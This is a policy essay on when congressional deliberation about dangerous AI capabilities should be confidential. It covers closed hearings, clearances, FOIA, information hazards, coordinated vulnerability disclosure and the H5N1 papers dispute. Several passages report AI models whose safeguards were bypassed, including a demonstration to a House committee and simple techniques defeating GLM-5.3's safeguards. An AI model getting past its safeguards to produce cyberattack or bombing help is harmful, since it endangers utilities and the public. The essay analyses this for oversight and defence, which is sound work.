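# When AI policy deliberation should be confidential, and how to keep it accountable

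## What is kept confidential, and how legislators are told in private

Legislatures in democracies do most of their formal work in public. Committees question witnesses in open hearings and record their votes, so that voters can see what their representatives knew when they made a law. Most legislatures make exceptions for facts that could do harm if everyone knew them, and some facts about artificial intelligence (AI) are now of this kind. Lawmakers who want to regulate a powerful AI model may need to know which computer systems it can break into, or how a criminal could misuse it. Confidential deliberation on AI policy means learning and discussing such things away from the public. In the US Congress, this can happen in a hearing that a committee has formally voted to close, or in a meeting in a legislator's office that nobody records.

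Suppose a committee of the US House of Representatives wants to know whether a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, can break into a power company's network. A government laboratory has tested the model and found that it can. The committee needs more detail to write a law, and several groups each hold part of it. The laboratory's staff know how the model got in, which was through a flaw in the utility's remote-access software that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The developer knows how it trained the model. Officials at two agencies have been arguing by email about how seriously to take the result. Each group would rather keep its part of the story out of the newspapers, for largely unrelated reasons.

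### Four reasons to withhold the answer

The laboratory's account of the break-in may be classified information, which is government information that an official has formally marked as secret because its release could damage national security. Presidents set the rules by executive order, and the agency that produces the information chooses its level. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (updated May 2026) lists three levels, based on whether release would cause damage to national security (Confidential), serious damage (Secret) or "exceptionally grave damage" (Top Secret). Further restrictions apply to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and to special access programs, which cover highly sensitive projects. Classification ordinarily covers only information that the government owns, produces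 or controls, so if the developer had run the same test in its own offices for its own purposes, the result would not be classified, however alarming.

The developer has commercial reasons to keep some information confidential. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes steps to protect, such as the data the developer used to train its model to find software flaws. Publishing trade secrets would mainly hurt the company, although a foreign government might benefit from the same details. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, lists trade secrets alongside executive privilege and tax records in a tip sheet on congressional access to information. No official checks the label before a company applies it, so a developer can also attach it to a test result that is merely embarrassing. Federal employees commit a crime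 if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, which gives agencies some reason to accept the label without questioning it.

Until the software's maker issues a fix for the flaw and the utility installs it, anyone who learns of the flaw can use it against this power company or any other that runs the same software. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker first and publish later, often after about 90 days. Such a flaw need not be classified, since a private researcher may have found it. Agencies and committees can still handle a report of it as controlled unclassified information, a label for unclassified documents that may be unfit for release. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 also keeps certain infrastructure information that companies volunteer to the government out of public records requests.

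Even if the officials' emails contain no dangerous technique, agencies protect them because officials might stop giving frank advice if they expected to read it in the press. US law calls this protection the deliberative process privilege, and it generally covers opinions and recommendations but not bare facts. For example, it covers an official's remark that a colleague has exaggerated the danger, but not the number of minutes the model took to enter the network, unless that number would reveal the opinion.

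A committee has good reason to keep these grounds separate, because a single document can contain material of every kind, and a refusal on one ground can keep the rest from being disclosed. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. That ban does little to help a committee that is told only "we cannot discuss that", since its members cannot tell which ground the speaker is relying on. The grounds also expire at different times. The need to hide a flaw ends once it is patched, perhaps within weeks, while classification can last for decades and a trade secret can last for as long as it keeps its value.

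### How a committee closes a hearing

If the committee wants the laboratory's staff to answer in full, it can hold a closed session, a hearing or meeting that excludes the public under the legislature's rules. Rule XI governs these sessions in the House, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) covers its main provisions. The chair announces the date, place and subject at least a week ahead. The chair can shorten that period for good cause if the senior member of the minority party agrees, or the committee can do so by a vote. The hearing opens in public. With a majority of its members present, the committee then votes on whether to close all or part of the hearing and records how each member voted.

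To close a hearing, members must determine that disclosure would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or violate a law or a House rule. A related provision lets them protect people whom the testimony would tend to defame, degrade or incriminate. Members can use the same procedure to close one additional day of hearings, and the committees on Appropriations, Armed Services, Homeland Security and Intelligence can close up to five additional consecutive days.

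The power-grid question would suit the House Committee on Homeland Security, which has a subcommittee for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Under its *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (2025), the committee transcribes all witness testimony at its hearings but has to publish transcripts only of open hearings. It posts recorded votes online within 48 hours, listing who voted each way. An outsider can therefore learn that a closed hearing on AI and the grid took place, and who voted to close it, without learning what the witnesses said.

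The House Intelligence Committee is less open to the public. Under its *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, two members are enough to close a hearing if one of them belongs to the minority party and votes on the motion. The committee posts its recorded votes on its website, except votes to close a hearing, briefing or meeting.

The Senate follows a similar procedure under Rule XXVI of the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*. After a senator moves to close and another seconds the motion, the committee may go behind closed doors to discuss only whether the subject qualifies. It must then return to open session at once for a recorded vote, which needs a majority of the committee's members. One such decision can cover meetings on the same subject for up to 14 calendar days. The Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's technology legislation,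 repeats the rule's six permitted grounds:

- secrets of national defense or foreign relations;
- the committee's own staff matters;
- accusations against a person, or an invasion of a person's privacy;
- the identity of informers, or details of a criminal investigation that must stay secret;
- trade secrets and commercial information, under certain conditions;
- anything else that a law or regulation requires the government to keep confidential.

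Senate committees can close a meeting to protect trade secrets, a ground that House rules do not list by name. It applies when an act of Congress requires confidentiality, or when the government obtained the information in confidence and disclosure would unduly injure the company's competitive position. An AI developer could therefore ask a Senate committee to close a meeting to protect its training methods. In the House, a claim of competitive harm alone would not be enough. The developer would have to show, for example, that disclosure would endanger national security or violate a law or House rule.

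Senate committees must also keep a complete transcript or recording of every meeting, open or closed, unless a majority of members votes not to. They post recordings of open meetings online within 21 business days and keep those of closed meetings private. At the Commerce Committee, witnesses and their lawyers can inspect the record of the witness's closed testimony under supervision and ask for corrections.

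These steps protect the public only when committees follow them. POGO objected in *Senate Committee—Breaking Rules and Not Giving Names* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had decided in a closed session whether to debate its annual defense bill in secret, although the committee's rules required an open vote. When a committee decides this in private, observers learn that the debate is closed but not which members wanted it closed.

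An entire chamber can also meet in secret, though the House almost never does. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* (2014) lists four secret House sessions since 1830, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 2008. Nearly all the confidential work of Congress happens in committees and smaller meetings.

### Who may hear the answer

Other House members can usually still attend a hearing that is closed to the public. Under House Rule XI, no committee except Ethics can bar a representative from a hearing unless the full House votes to allow it. The Intelligence Committee's own rules are stricter. Representatives who are not on the committee must request access in writing and give a reason, and the committee may admit them, refuse them, or offer the material in another form. Those it admits may not take part in the proceedings.

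Members of Congress do not need security clearances. A clearance is a federal agency's finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) traces the members' exemption to the Constitution, which sets the qualifications for serving in Congress. Adding another qualification would require a constitutional amendment, and an agency that could refuse clearance to an elected member would have a say in who could do the job. By tradition, members are also considered trustworthy because they were elected. A federal statute exempts them from its clearance requirements, along with the president, the vice president, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the president.

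Staff have no such presumption, which matters a good deal on a subject as technical as AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, each representative may have at most two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. House aides cannot get interim clearances. Senators are also limited to two cleared aides, plus a cleared system administrator and one visiting fellow or official who brings a clearance from an executive agency. Senators on certain committees, including Armed Services and Foreign Relations, may have one more. The Commerce Committee is not on that list, despite its work on technology. For committee staff, each committee's chair decides which positions need clearances.

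Clearances can also take months. The Congressional Research Service reported that in fiscal year 2019, the fastest 90 percent took an average of 125 days at the Secret level and 172 days at Top Secret. If requests from Congress move at that pace, a representative who hires a machine-learning engineer to help explain the break-in could wait almost six months before the engineer can read the file, and the developer may have released a stronger model by then.

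Every representative must swear, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information without the House's authority. The House Homeland Security Committee requires a second oath before its members and staff can see such material. Senators take no secrecy oath, but their cleared staff must sign nondisclosure agreements. The House oath covers only classified information, so a representative would not break it by repeating an AI company's trade secret or describing an unpatched flaw that no agency had classified.

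Congress uses physical controls as well as promises. In the House, Top Secret material may be kept only in a room that meets the government's standards for a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which is built to prevent eavesdropping and unauthorized entry. The Senate forbids storing such material in senators' personal offices or discussing information above the Secret level there. A uniformed police officer guards the entrance to the House Intelligence Committee's offices at all times.

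Limits on notes may have more effect on what legislators can do with what they learn. Members of Congress may read the records of Homeland Security's closed sessions but may not copy them or take personal notes. Notes that outside members or staff take from the Intelligence Committee's classified files stay with the committee, which also logs who saw what and when. Someone who has read how the model entered the grid must therefore rely on memory for the details. A representative without a cleared technical aide cannot take a page of notes to an independent engineer and ask whether the laboratory's reasoning is sound.

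The executive branch normally reports intelligence activities to the full House and Senate intelligence committees. In certain situations, it may report a covert operation only to the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior majority and minority members of the two intelligence committees. By custom, it may also limit some other sensitive intelligence to the "Four Corners", the four senior committee members in that group. A laboratory test of an AI model would not normally qualify for either kind of limited reporting. But if the United States used the same model to attack a foreign power grid in a covert operation, the Gang of Eight might learn of it while the committees that write AI law were not told.

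### Why the executive still controls most access

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but this does not entitle them to see every classified file. The executive branch also requires a "need to know", meaning a reason connected with official duties for seeing the particular information. The Congressional Research Service noted that the office overseeing classification has taken the view that this requirement covers members too. According to that office, agencies provide what Congress needs for its legislative functions, for instance to members of a committee that oversees a classified program. In practice, an agency often makes the first judgment about what those functions require.

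The Law Library of Congress' *Congressional Access to National Security* (2009) reproduces the Justice Department's position that presidents since George Washington have insisted on executive control of national security information where they found it necessary. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the president's power over classified information mainly to the office of commander in chief, but the case concerned an employee's security clearance, not what Congress may see. Congress bases its claim to this information on its constitutional duties to make laws, grant money and oversee the executive. The two branches mostly settle their differences by negotiation.

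Committee rules also accommodate the agencies' wishes. The chair of the House Intelligence Committee may agree to restrict even its own members' access to certain material if the executive branch asks in writing. The committee must consult the director of national intelligence before deciding on a request from a member outside the committee. The Homeland Security Committee returns executive documents that are not part of its hearing record to the agency that lent them as soon as practicable. Both chambers still have procedures that let a committee release secrets, but it can release only information it already has.

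The executive branch has less control over information held by AI companies. A developer that ran its own break-in tests can describe them to a committee without any agency's approval. If it refuses, the chair of the Homeland Security committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. The difficulty is knowing what to ask for, since a committee can hardly demand the result of a test it doesn't know about.

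### A closed session and a private briefing

A private briefing is a meeting where officials or companies inform legislators or their staff outside the rules for hearings. It may or may not be classified. Congress held such briefings on AI models in 2026. A briefing resembles a closed hearing in that experts talk to legislators without the public present, but the rules of the House Committee on Homeland Security show how much the two differ formally.

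| | Closed hearing | Member briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting out the public | Recorded vote in open session, on listed grounds | No vote |
| Notice | Public announcement, normally a week ahead | Notice from the chair, if practicable three days ahead |
| Oath | Chair may put witnesses under oath | No provision |
| Speakers' interests | Outside witnesses disclose related federal grants and foreign payments | No provision |
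| Record | Transcript of each witness's testimony | No provision |
| Repeating what speakers said | Barred, classified or not | Barred for classified and controlled information |

Committees can do more than the rules require. The Intelligence Committee, whose briefings are always closed to the public, evidently transcribes some of them, because it has a procedure for showing briefing transcripts to the agencies that took part. It also forbids its members to reveal the substance of any closed event, classified or not. Other briefings leave no record except the memories of those present. When a company's staff visit a single legislator's office, even the requirement that a chair give notice does not apply.

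As the last row of the table shows, a company's trade secrets get less protection in an unclassified briefing than in a closed hearing. If the AI developer testifies in a closed hearing at Homeland Security, the committee's rule against disclosing closed testimony protects everything it tells the members. If it gives the same account in an unclassified briefing, neither that rule nor the House oath applies, and the developer depends on its listeners' discretion. Briefings do have advantages. Staff can ask long technical questions without the five-minute limit that governs members at hearings, and a chair can arrange a briefing quickly, without assembling a majority of the committee to vote. Skipping the vote also means the public has none to look up.

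### Public records requests

Journalists and advocacy groups who want to reconstruct such a meeting often begin with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone, citizen or not, request federal agency records without giving a reason. Congress passed it in 1966 to end what it saw as improper secrecy in the executive branch. An agency that refuses a request must justify the refusal. The act's nine exemptions protect most of the withheld material in the power-grid case, including classified information, trade secrets and officials' internal deliberations. No exemption specifically covers unpatched flaws, so an agency would have to use one of the others, such as the exemption for information that a separate statute makes confidential.

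The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, which falls outside its definition of an agency, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* explains. The act therefore does not require a committee to release its notes on an AI briefing. Defenders of the exclusion can cite constitutional protections for legislators' speech and for each chamber's control of its own journal. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023) raises both points, along with the practical issue that hundreds of congressional offices keep their own records.

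However, people can request an agency's copy of the same material, such as slides the laboratory sent to a committee. The agency can refuse to treat the slides as its own records only if Congress has clearly shown that it intends to control them. Courts have rejected sweeping claims of control, as well as objections that Congress raised only after a lawsuit began. A committee that wants the slides to stay private must therefore make that clear when it asks for them. When a company briefs a legislator directly, people can't request the records this way, because neither the company nor the legislator is an agency.

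FOIA also affects what legislators themselves can see. The act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", and in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979) a federal appeals court held that this protects individual members as well as committees. The Justice Department reads "Congress" more narrowly, and its guidance tells agencies that they may withhold exempt records from a member who is not acting as chair of a committee or subcommittee. Under that guidance, a committee chair in the power-grid case could insist on seeing the officials' emails, while a junior member who had written an AI bill might receive the same redacted pages as a reporter.

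### State legislatures and other parliaments

State legislators have passed AI laws of their own, but they have less access to federal secrets than members of Congress. Federal law does not exempt them from needing security clearances, and only a federal agency can sponsor someone for one, so they depend on what the federal government chooses to share about a classified test. MuckRock's *Reminder that Congress is (increasingly) exempt from FOIA* contrasts Congress's exemption with the rules in a majority of states, where legislators' own records tend to be more open to the public. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created by a 2017 statute, requires its members to obtain clearances and swear an oath of secrecy. In the United Kingdom, Parliament appoints the Intelligence and Security Committee from the prime minister's nominees, and the prime minister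 can require it to remove sensitive passages from its reports. The British Freedom of Information Act, unlike its American counterpart, covers the national legislature, with an exemption for parliamentary privilege.

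## The case for secrecy: some facts do harm once published

The simplest argument for briefing legislators in confidence is that publishing some of what they hear would help people do harm. The clearest example is the unfixed flaw in the power company's software. People who make this argument can agree that legislatures should normally work in the open and still hold that certain facts are exceptions, though it is hard to say which ones.

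### What counts as an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the problem its usual name. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread, or potential spread, of true information. The definition excludes harm from lies and mistakes.

Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Because of such details, a US advisory board asked two journals in 2011 to cut the methods from papers on bird flu. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without details. For example, merely knowing that a fission bomb is possible can lead a capable team to start work on one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that was already public. An engineering report on a weak point in the grid might sit unread for years until a committee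 holds hearings about it. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and public worry about one of them narrows their search.

Bostrom also sorted information hazards by the harm they do. Information can strengthen an enemy, help a business rival or embarrass someone, and his list includes the "spoiler hazard" of learning how a film ends. By his definition, a company whose model fails a safety test faces an information hazard even if publishing the result would make everyone else safer. Calling a fact an information hazard therefore doesn't show that anyone should hide it, because Bostrom listed harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness. He thought the best response was often to do nothing, and warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

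### The argument in five premises

To justify withholding a particular fact, a committee has to show more than that publication could hurt someone. The full argument has five premises:

1. The fact helps people who want to do harm.
2. They would not soon find it out anyway.
3. Publishing it would help defenders less than attackers.
4. A smaller group can act on it.
5. That group can keep the secret.

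While all of these conditions hold, the small group should have the fact and the public should not. Much of the reasoning behind them comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. In 2019 its developer, OpenAI, delayed releasing the larger versions because people could use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own version, that defenders needed to study the real one, and that obscurity protects nobody. Two master's students built and published a copy to show how easy it was. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether arguments that suit software flaws also suit AI.

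Whether a fact helps attackers depends on what they can do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to matter most to people skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves, a range they called the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made attack code widens that range, since people with little expertise can run it. Attackers may use few of the flaws that become public, but that is weak evidence of what they would do with an unfixed flaw, because software makers usually put a flaw on public record once they have a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's tally of flaws credited to the AI developer Anthropic, lists 442 in public records and only two that attackers have used.

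The premise that attackers would not soon find out anyway has become much harder to defend. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Chinese model anyone can download had similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer and had an interest in defending its own restricted release.

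Defenders of secrecy can reply that a five-month head start is still worth having. According to Anthropic, the program's members used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the most skilled attackers are a poor guide to the harm of publishing, because many others could not have made the discovery themselves. They also reject the excuse that another group will publish soon anyway. Every group could say that, so they want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow.

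Neither reply helps when attackers already know the fact. In spring 2026 members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards bypassed, which included ways to plan a bombing. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that most of it was "readily off the shelf". If he was right, keeping the existence of such tools secret would have protected very little.

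Publishing can also help defenders, and how much depends on the kind of danger. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have known anyway, whether a good remedy exists, and how easily it can be distributed. By these tests, publishing a software flaw helps defenders a lot, because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter. Door locks fall in between. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

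Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be as hard to remedy as the locks. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They did not weigh the wider benefits of openness, including the public's ability to oversee science. A committee that accepts their conclusion must still weigh those benefits.

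Defenders need to know about a danger to prepare for it, but a warning can often leave out the dangerous details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial of such warnings in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team names the product, its maker and the date the details are due to come out (Willis, 2025).

Keeping a secret within a small group makes sense only if someone in the group can act on it, and a small group may leave out people who could have helped. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code prompts programmers to fix it, whereas an army has little to learn from outsiders about where to put its land mines. Whoever holds the secret should therefore choose recipients by what they can do with it. Legislators cannot repair software, but they can fund repairs or change the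 law, and for that they usually need to know how many flaws there are and how serious they are. Members of Congress who are not allowed to take notes, and whose aides may lack clearances, could do little with the code itself. The premise that some facts do harm once published therefore often justifies keeping technical details from Congress as well as from the public.

Finally, the group has to keep the secret. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts at suppression make people curious, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, and turned a rather dull book into a bestseller. In software, a fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions. Silvanovich (2026) wrote for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI models have made this comparison so fast that defenders might as well assume attacks begin the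 moment a fix appears. Still, a few engineers have to keep the details secret only until the fix is ready, and they can admit in the meantime that a flaw exists.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers follow the same reasoning when they tell a product's maker about a flaw first and publish it later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The researcher sets the publication date when reporting the flaw, which gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly, before attackers can read the details.

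Until November 2026, Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy gave makers 90 days to fix a security flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix. If a maker fixed a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If the maker had no fix by day 90, Project Zero normally published anyway, though it might allow two more weeks for a fix that was nearly ready. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had seven days to fix it.

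Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is reasonable if other people are unlikely to find it in that time. If attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding it in any given month, the chance over three months is about 6 percent, and the maker can take its time fixing it. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, the chance over three months is about 49 percent, and waiting is much riskier.

AI has probably raised the figure, although nobody in this debate has measured it directly. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from 95 flaws that AI systems had discovered, ten models together found 84 of the flaws again. Twelve runs across three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. A benchmark makes the search easier, though, because its builders have already picked software that contains a flaw.

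People who maintain open-source software disagree about whether to treat a flaw found with a publicly available AI model as already public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argued that they should, because several groups had reported the same flaw while it was supposed to be secret. Holt (2026), who maintains a smaller project, had argued a few weeks earlier that a flaw AI could find is not necessarily one that anybody is looking for. He did not expect 90 days of secrecy, but he wanted at least a few days to test a fix before releasing it.

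Meanwhile, the number of known but unfixed flaws has grown. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, and as far as it knew they had fixed 629, or about one in eight. Anthropic cautions that fixes take a long time to write, so they lag behind reports.

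VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than eight weeks earlier. Over the same period, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some of the increase may only reflect when Anthropic updated the ledger, which it does in occasional batches. The count also can't show whether criminals have found the flaws, because they wouldn't report them.

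Both organizations responded by keeping flaws secret for less time. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and began publishing 90 days after each report, whether or not a fix exists. It will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. It is shortening the period in steps because makers warned that a sudden cut would expose users before companies had learned to work faster, and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline.

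Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), reports from January 2027 onward will stay private for 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a fix before it publishes the full technical details, a delay that Silvanovich considers useless against attackers with good models. Anthropic will also negotiate longer periods for flaws that are hard to repair, including some in critical infrastructure. These extensions matter for power companies, which are worse off if a flaw is published before they can install a fix, unless attackers have already found it.

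### A briefing in five parts

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about their new models with hacking abilities. Suppose a developer gives a similar classified briefing about a model that can break into power companies' networks, and its slides cover five things. The premises hold for some of these things but not for others.

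| Item | Keep it from the public? | For how long? | Who should have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the ability exists | No, apart from a short head start for defenders | A few weeks at most | Everyone |
| Test scores | Only the parts that identify real systems | Until those systems are fixed | Everyone for the totals; testers and system operators for the rest |
| Specific unpatched flaws | Yes | Until a fix is out, or an agreed deadline passes | Software makers, affected utilities and official coordinators |
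| The method that draws the ability out | Yes | Until it stops working or becomes common knowledge | Other developers and government testers |
| What the company wants Congress to do | No | No time at all | Everyone |

Announcing that the ability exists creates an idea hazard, since it shows rival developers and foreign governments what they could achieve. But they may well find out soon anyway, as the five-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 suggests, and utilities have no reason to prepare for an attack they think is impossible. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do but restricted who could use it. A short delay makes sense if it lets defenders start work first, and the company can name the end date when it asks for one.

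A model's overall scores might show that it broke into 14 of 20 simulated networks. An attacker with access to the model could find this out by trying, and one without access would gain little from knowing it. Outsiders, however, can use the scores to compare models and to check whether the company's account changes from year to year. The US government keeps some of its own cyber tests classified, but its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities in September 2026. If the results are broken down by product and show that the model defeated one brand of control system every time, attackers could use that detail to choose targets. Only the people who run or test those systems need it before the weakness is fixed.

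The specific flaws are the clearest case for secrecy. A description of a flaw is close to instructions for exploiting it, and the maker can act on it while the public mostly cannot. Flaws should normally stay secret for a month or so, and longer only if the maker and the utilities have a dated plan for the repair. If attackers are already using a flaw, the usual limit is a week, and utilities need a warning at once. Legislators should hear how many flaws there are, how serious they are, how many utilities run the software and when the deadline falls, but they don't need to know the flaws themselves.

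A committee may reasonably worry that the company has exaggerated the number. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match. A match shows that the company has not rewritten its finding since it posted the code. It doesn't show that the flaw is serious, so a committee would still want an independent engineer to examine a sample. The ledger keeps the name of the software secret until the deadline, whereas Project Zero's 2025 trial named the product within about a week. If only a handful of companies make the software that runs power stations, the ledger's approach is safer, because naming one could considerably narrow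 an attacker's search.

The method for drawing the ability out might be a set of instructions, a way of linking the model to hacking tools, or a trick that gets past its safeguards. It can stay dangerous longer than any single flaw, because it may work against thousands of systems and no single patch ends the danger. If it works on a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can't withdraw the copies. Other developers and government testers need the method, because without it they may report that a dangerous model is safe. Legislators need to know that the method exists and how much skill and money it takes. The secrecy should end when the method stops working or becomes widely known, and someone outside the company should check every few months whether that has happened. Secrecy may achieve little for a model like GLM-5.3, whose safeguards failed against simple techniques.

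The company might ask Congress for a federal law that overrides state AI laws, or for money to help utilities repair their software. The case for secrecy fails here at its first premise, because knowing what a company wants from lawmakers does not help anyone break into a power station. If the request were published, the people it would affect, including state legislators, rival companies and the utilities' customers, could point out mistakes or propose something better. Publication might harm the company by revealing its strategy to a rival, but it would not make the public less safe.

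The developer could object that its request makes no sense without the dangerous facts. For instance, it may want emergency funds for one particular repair. In that case it can publish the request and the amount but leave out the name of the software. Some people would defend keeping the conversation private by arguing that companies and officials speak more frankly when nobody is watching. That argument has nothing to do with danger, and it is a poor reason to hold the conversation in a classified briefing, because the rules that protect the flaws would then cover the lobbying too. The committee can ask the company to put its request in a public letter and discuss only the rest in the briefing.

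## How biosecurity has handled dangerous findings

Biologists had to decide how to handle dangerous findings well before AI developers did, and they have left a fuller record of their arguments. Some of their work is dual-use research, whose results could be used for good or harm. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, may help health officials prepare for an epidemic or help someone start one. The best-known dispute was over two papers on bird flu, which journals held back for several months and then published.

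### The two papers

In the fall of 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each reviewing a paper about H5N1, a strain of bird flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily among people. The *Science* paper came from Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and the *Nature* paper came from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin. Both groups had made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for humans.

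The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies. It also managed the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the government on dual-use research. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that would let a reader repeat the work. The board later explained in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that it wanted the world to learn that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, while giving as little help as possible to anyone who hoped to cause one. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

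Many flu researchers objected. Peter Palese, a virologist who had helped reconstruct the 1918 pandemic flu virus, publicly rejected the advice on January 12, 2012, according to Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute. On January 20, a group of flu scientists that included Fouchier and Kawaoka announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind to give governments time to work out rules. The pause ended up lasting about a year.

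In February the World Health Organization brought flu experts and officials together in Geneva. According to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and cleared up some misunderstandings about their results, and the group did not support redaction. Both researchers then revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked its board to review them again.

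The board met in closed session on March 29 and 30. Members read the new versions, questioned the authors, heard unpublished evidence about how the virus was changing in the wild, and received a classified briefing on security. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted twelve to six to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

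The two sides disagreed about what a reader could do with Fouchier's manuscript. The twelve in the majority thought that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so nobody could soon misuse the data. The six in the minority thought that the viruses appeared to be both, and that the paper would directly help someone planning harm. They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected health officials to use the findings to watch for dangerous strains in birds and to choose vaccines. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Eighteen specialists who had the manuscript therefore could not agree on two premises of the case for secrecy, that a fact helps attackers and that publishing it would help defenders less.

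The majority also worried that other countries might stop cooperating on flu if the United States appeared to be withholding health information. The board still advised that Fouchier's paper omit some of the additional information he had shared during its discussions, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). The health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

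### The complaint about the agenda

Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom the board reported, and copied it to his fellow members. He accused officials of steering the March meeting with an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", as Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. An NIH office had chosen the agenda and speakers, and NIH had funded the research under review.

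Patterson rejected the charge point by point, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Some of Osterholm's claims rested on misunderstandings, Patterson wrote, and Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when there was a chance to do so. (Osterholm directed the Minnesota center whose news service carried the story.)

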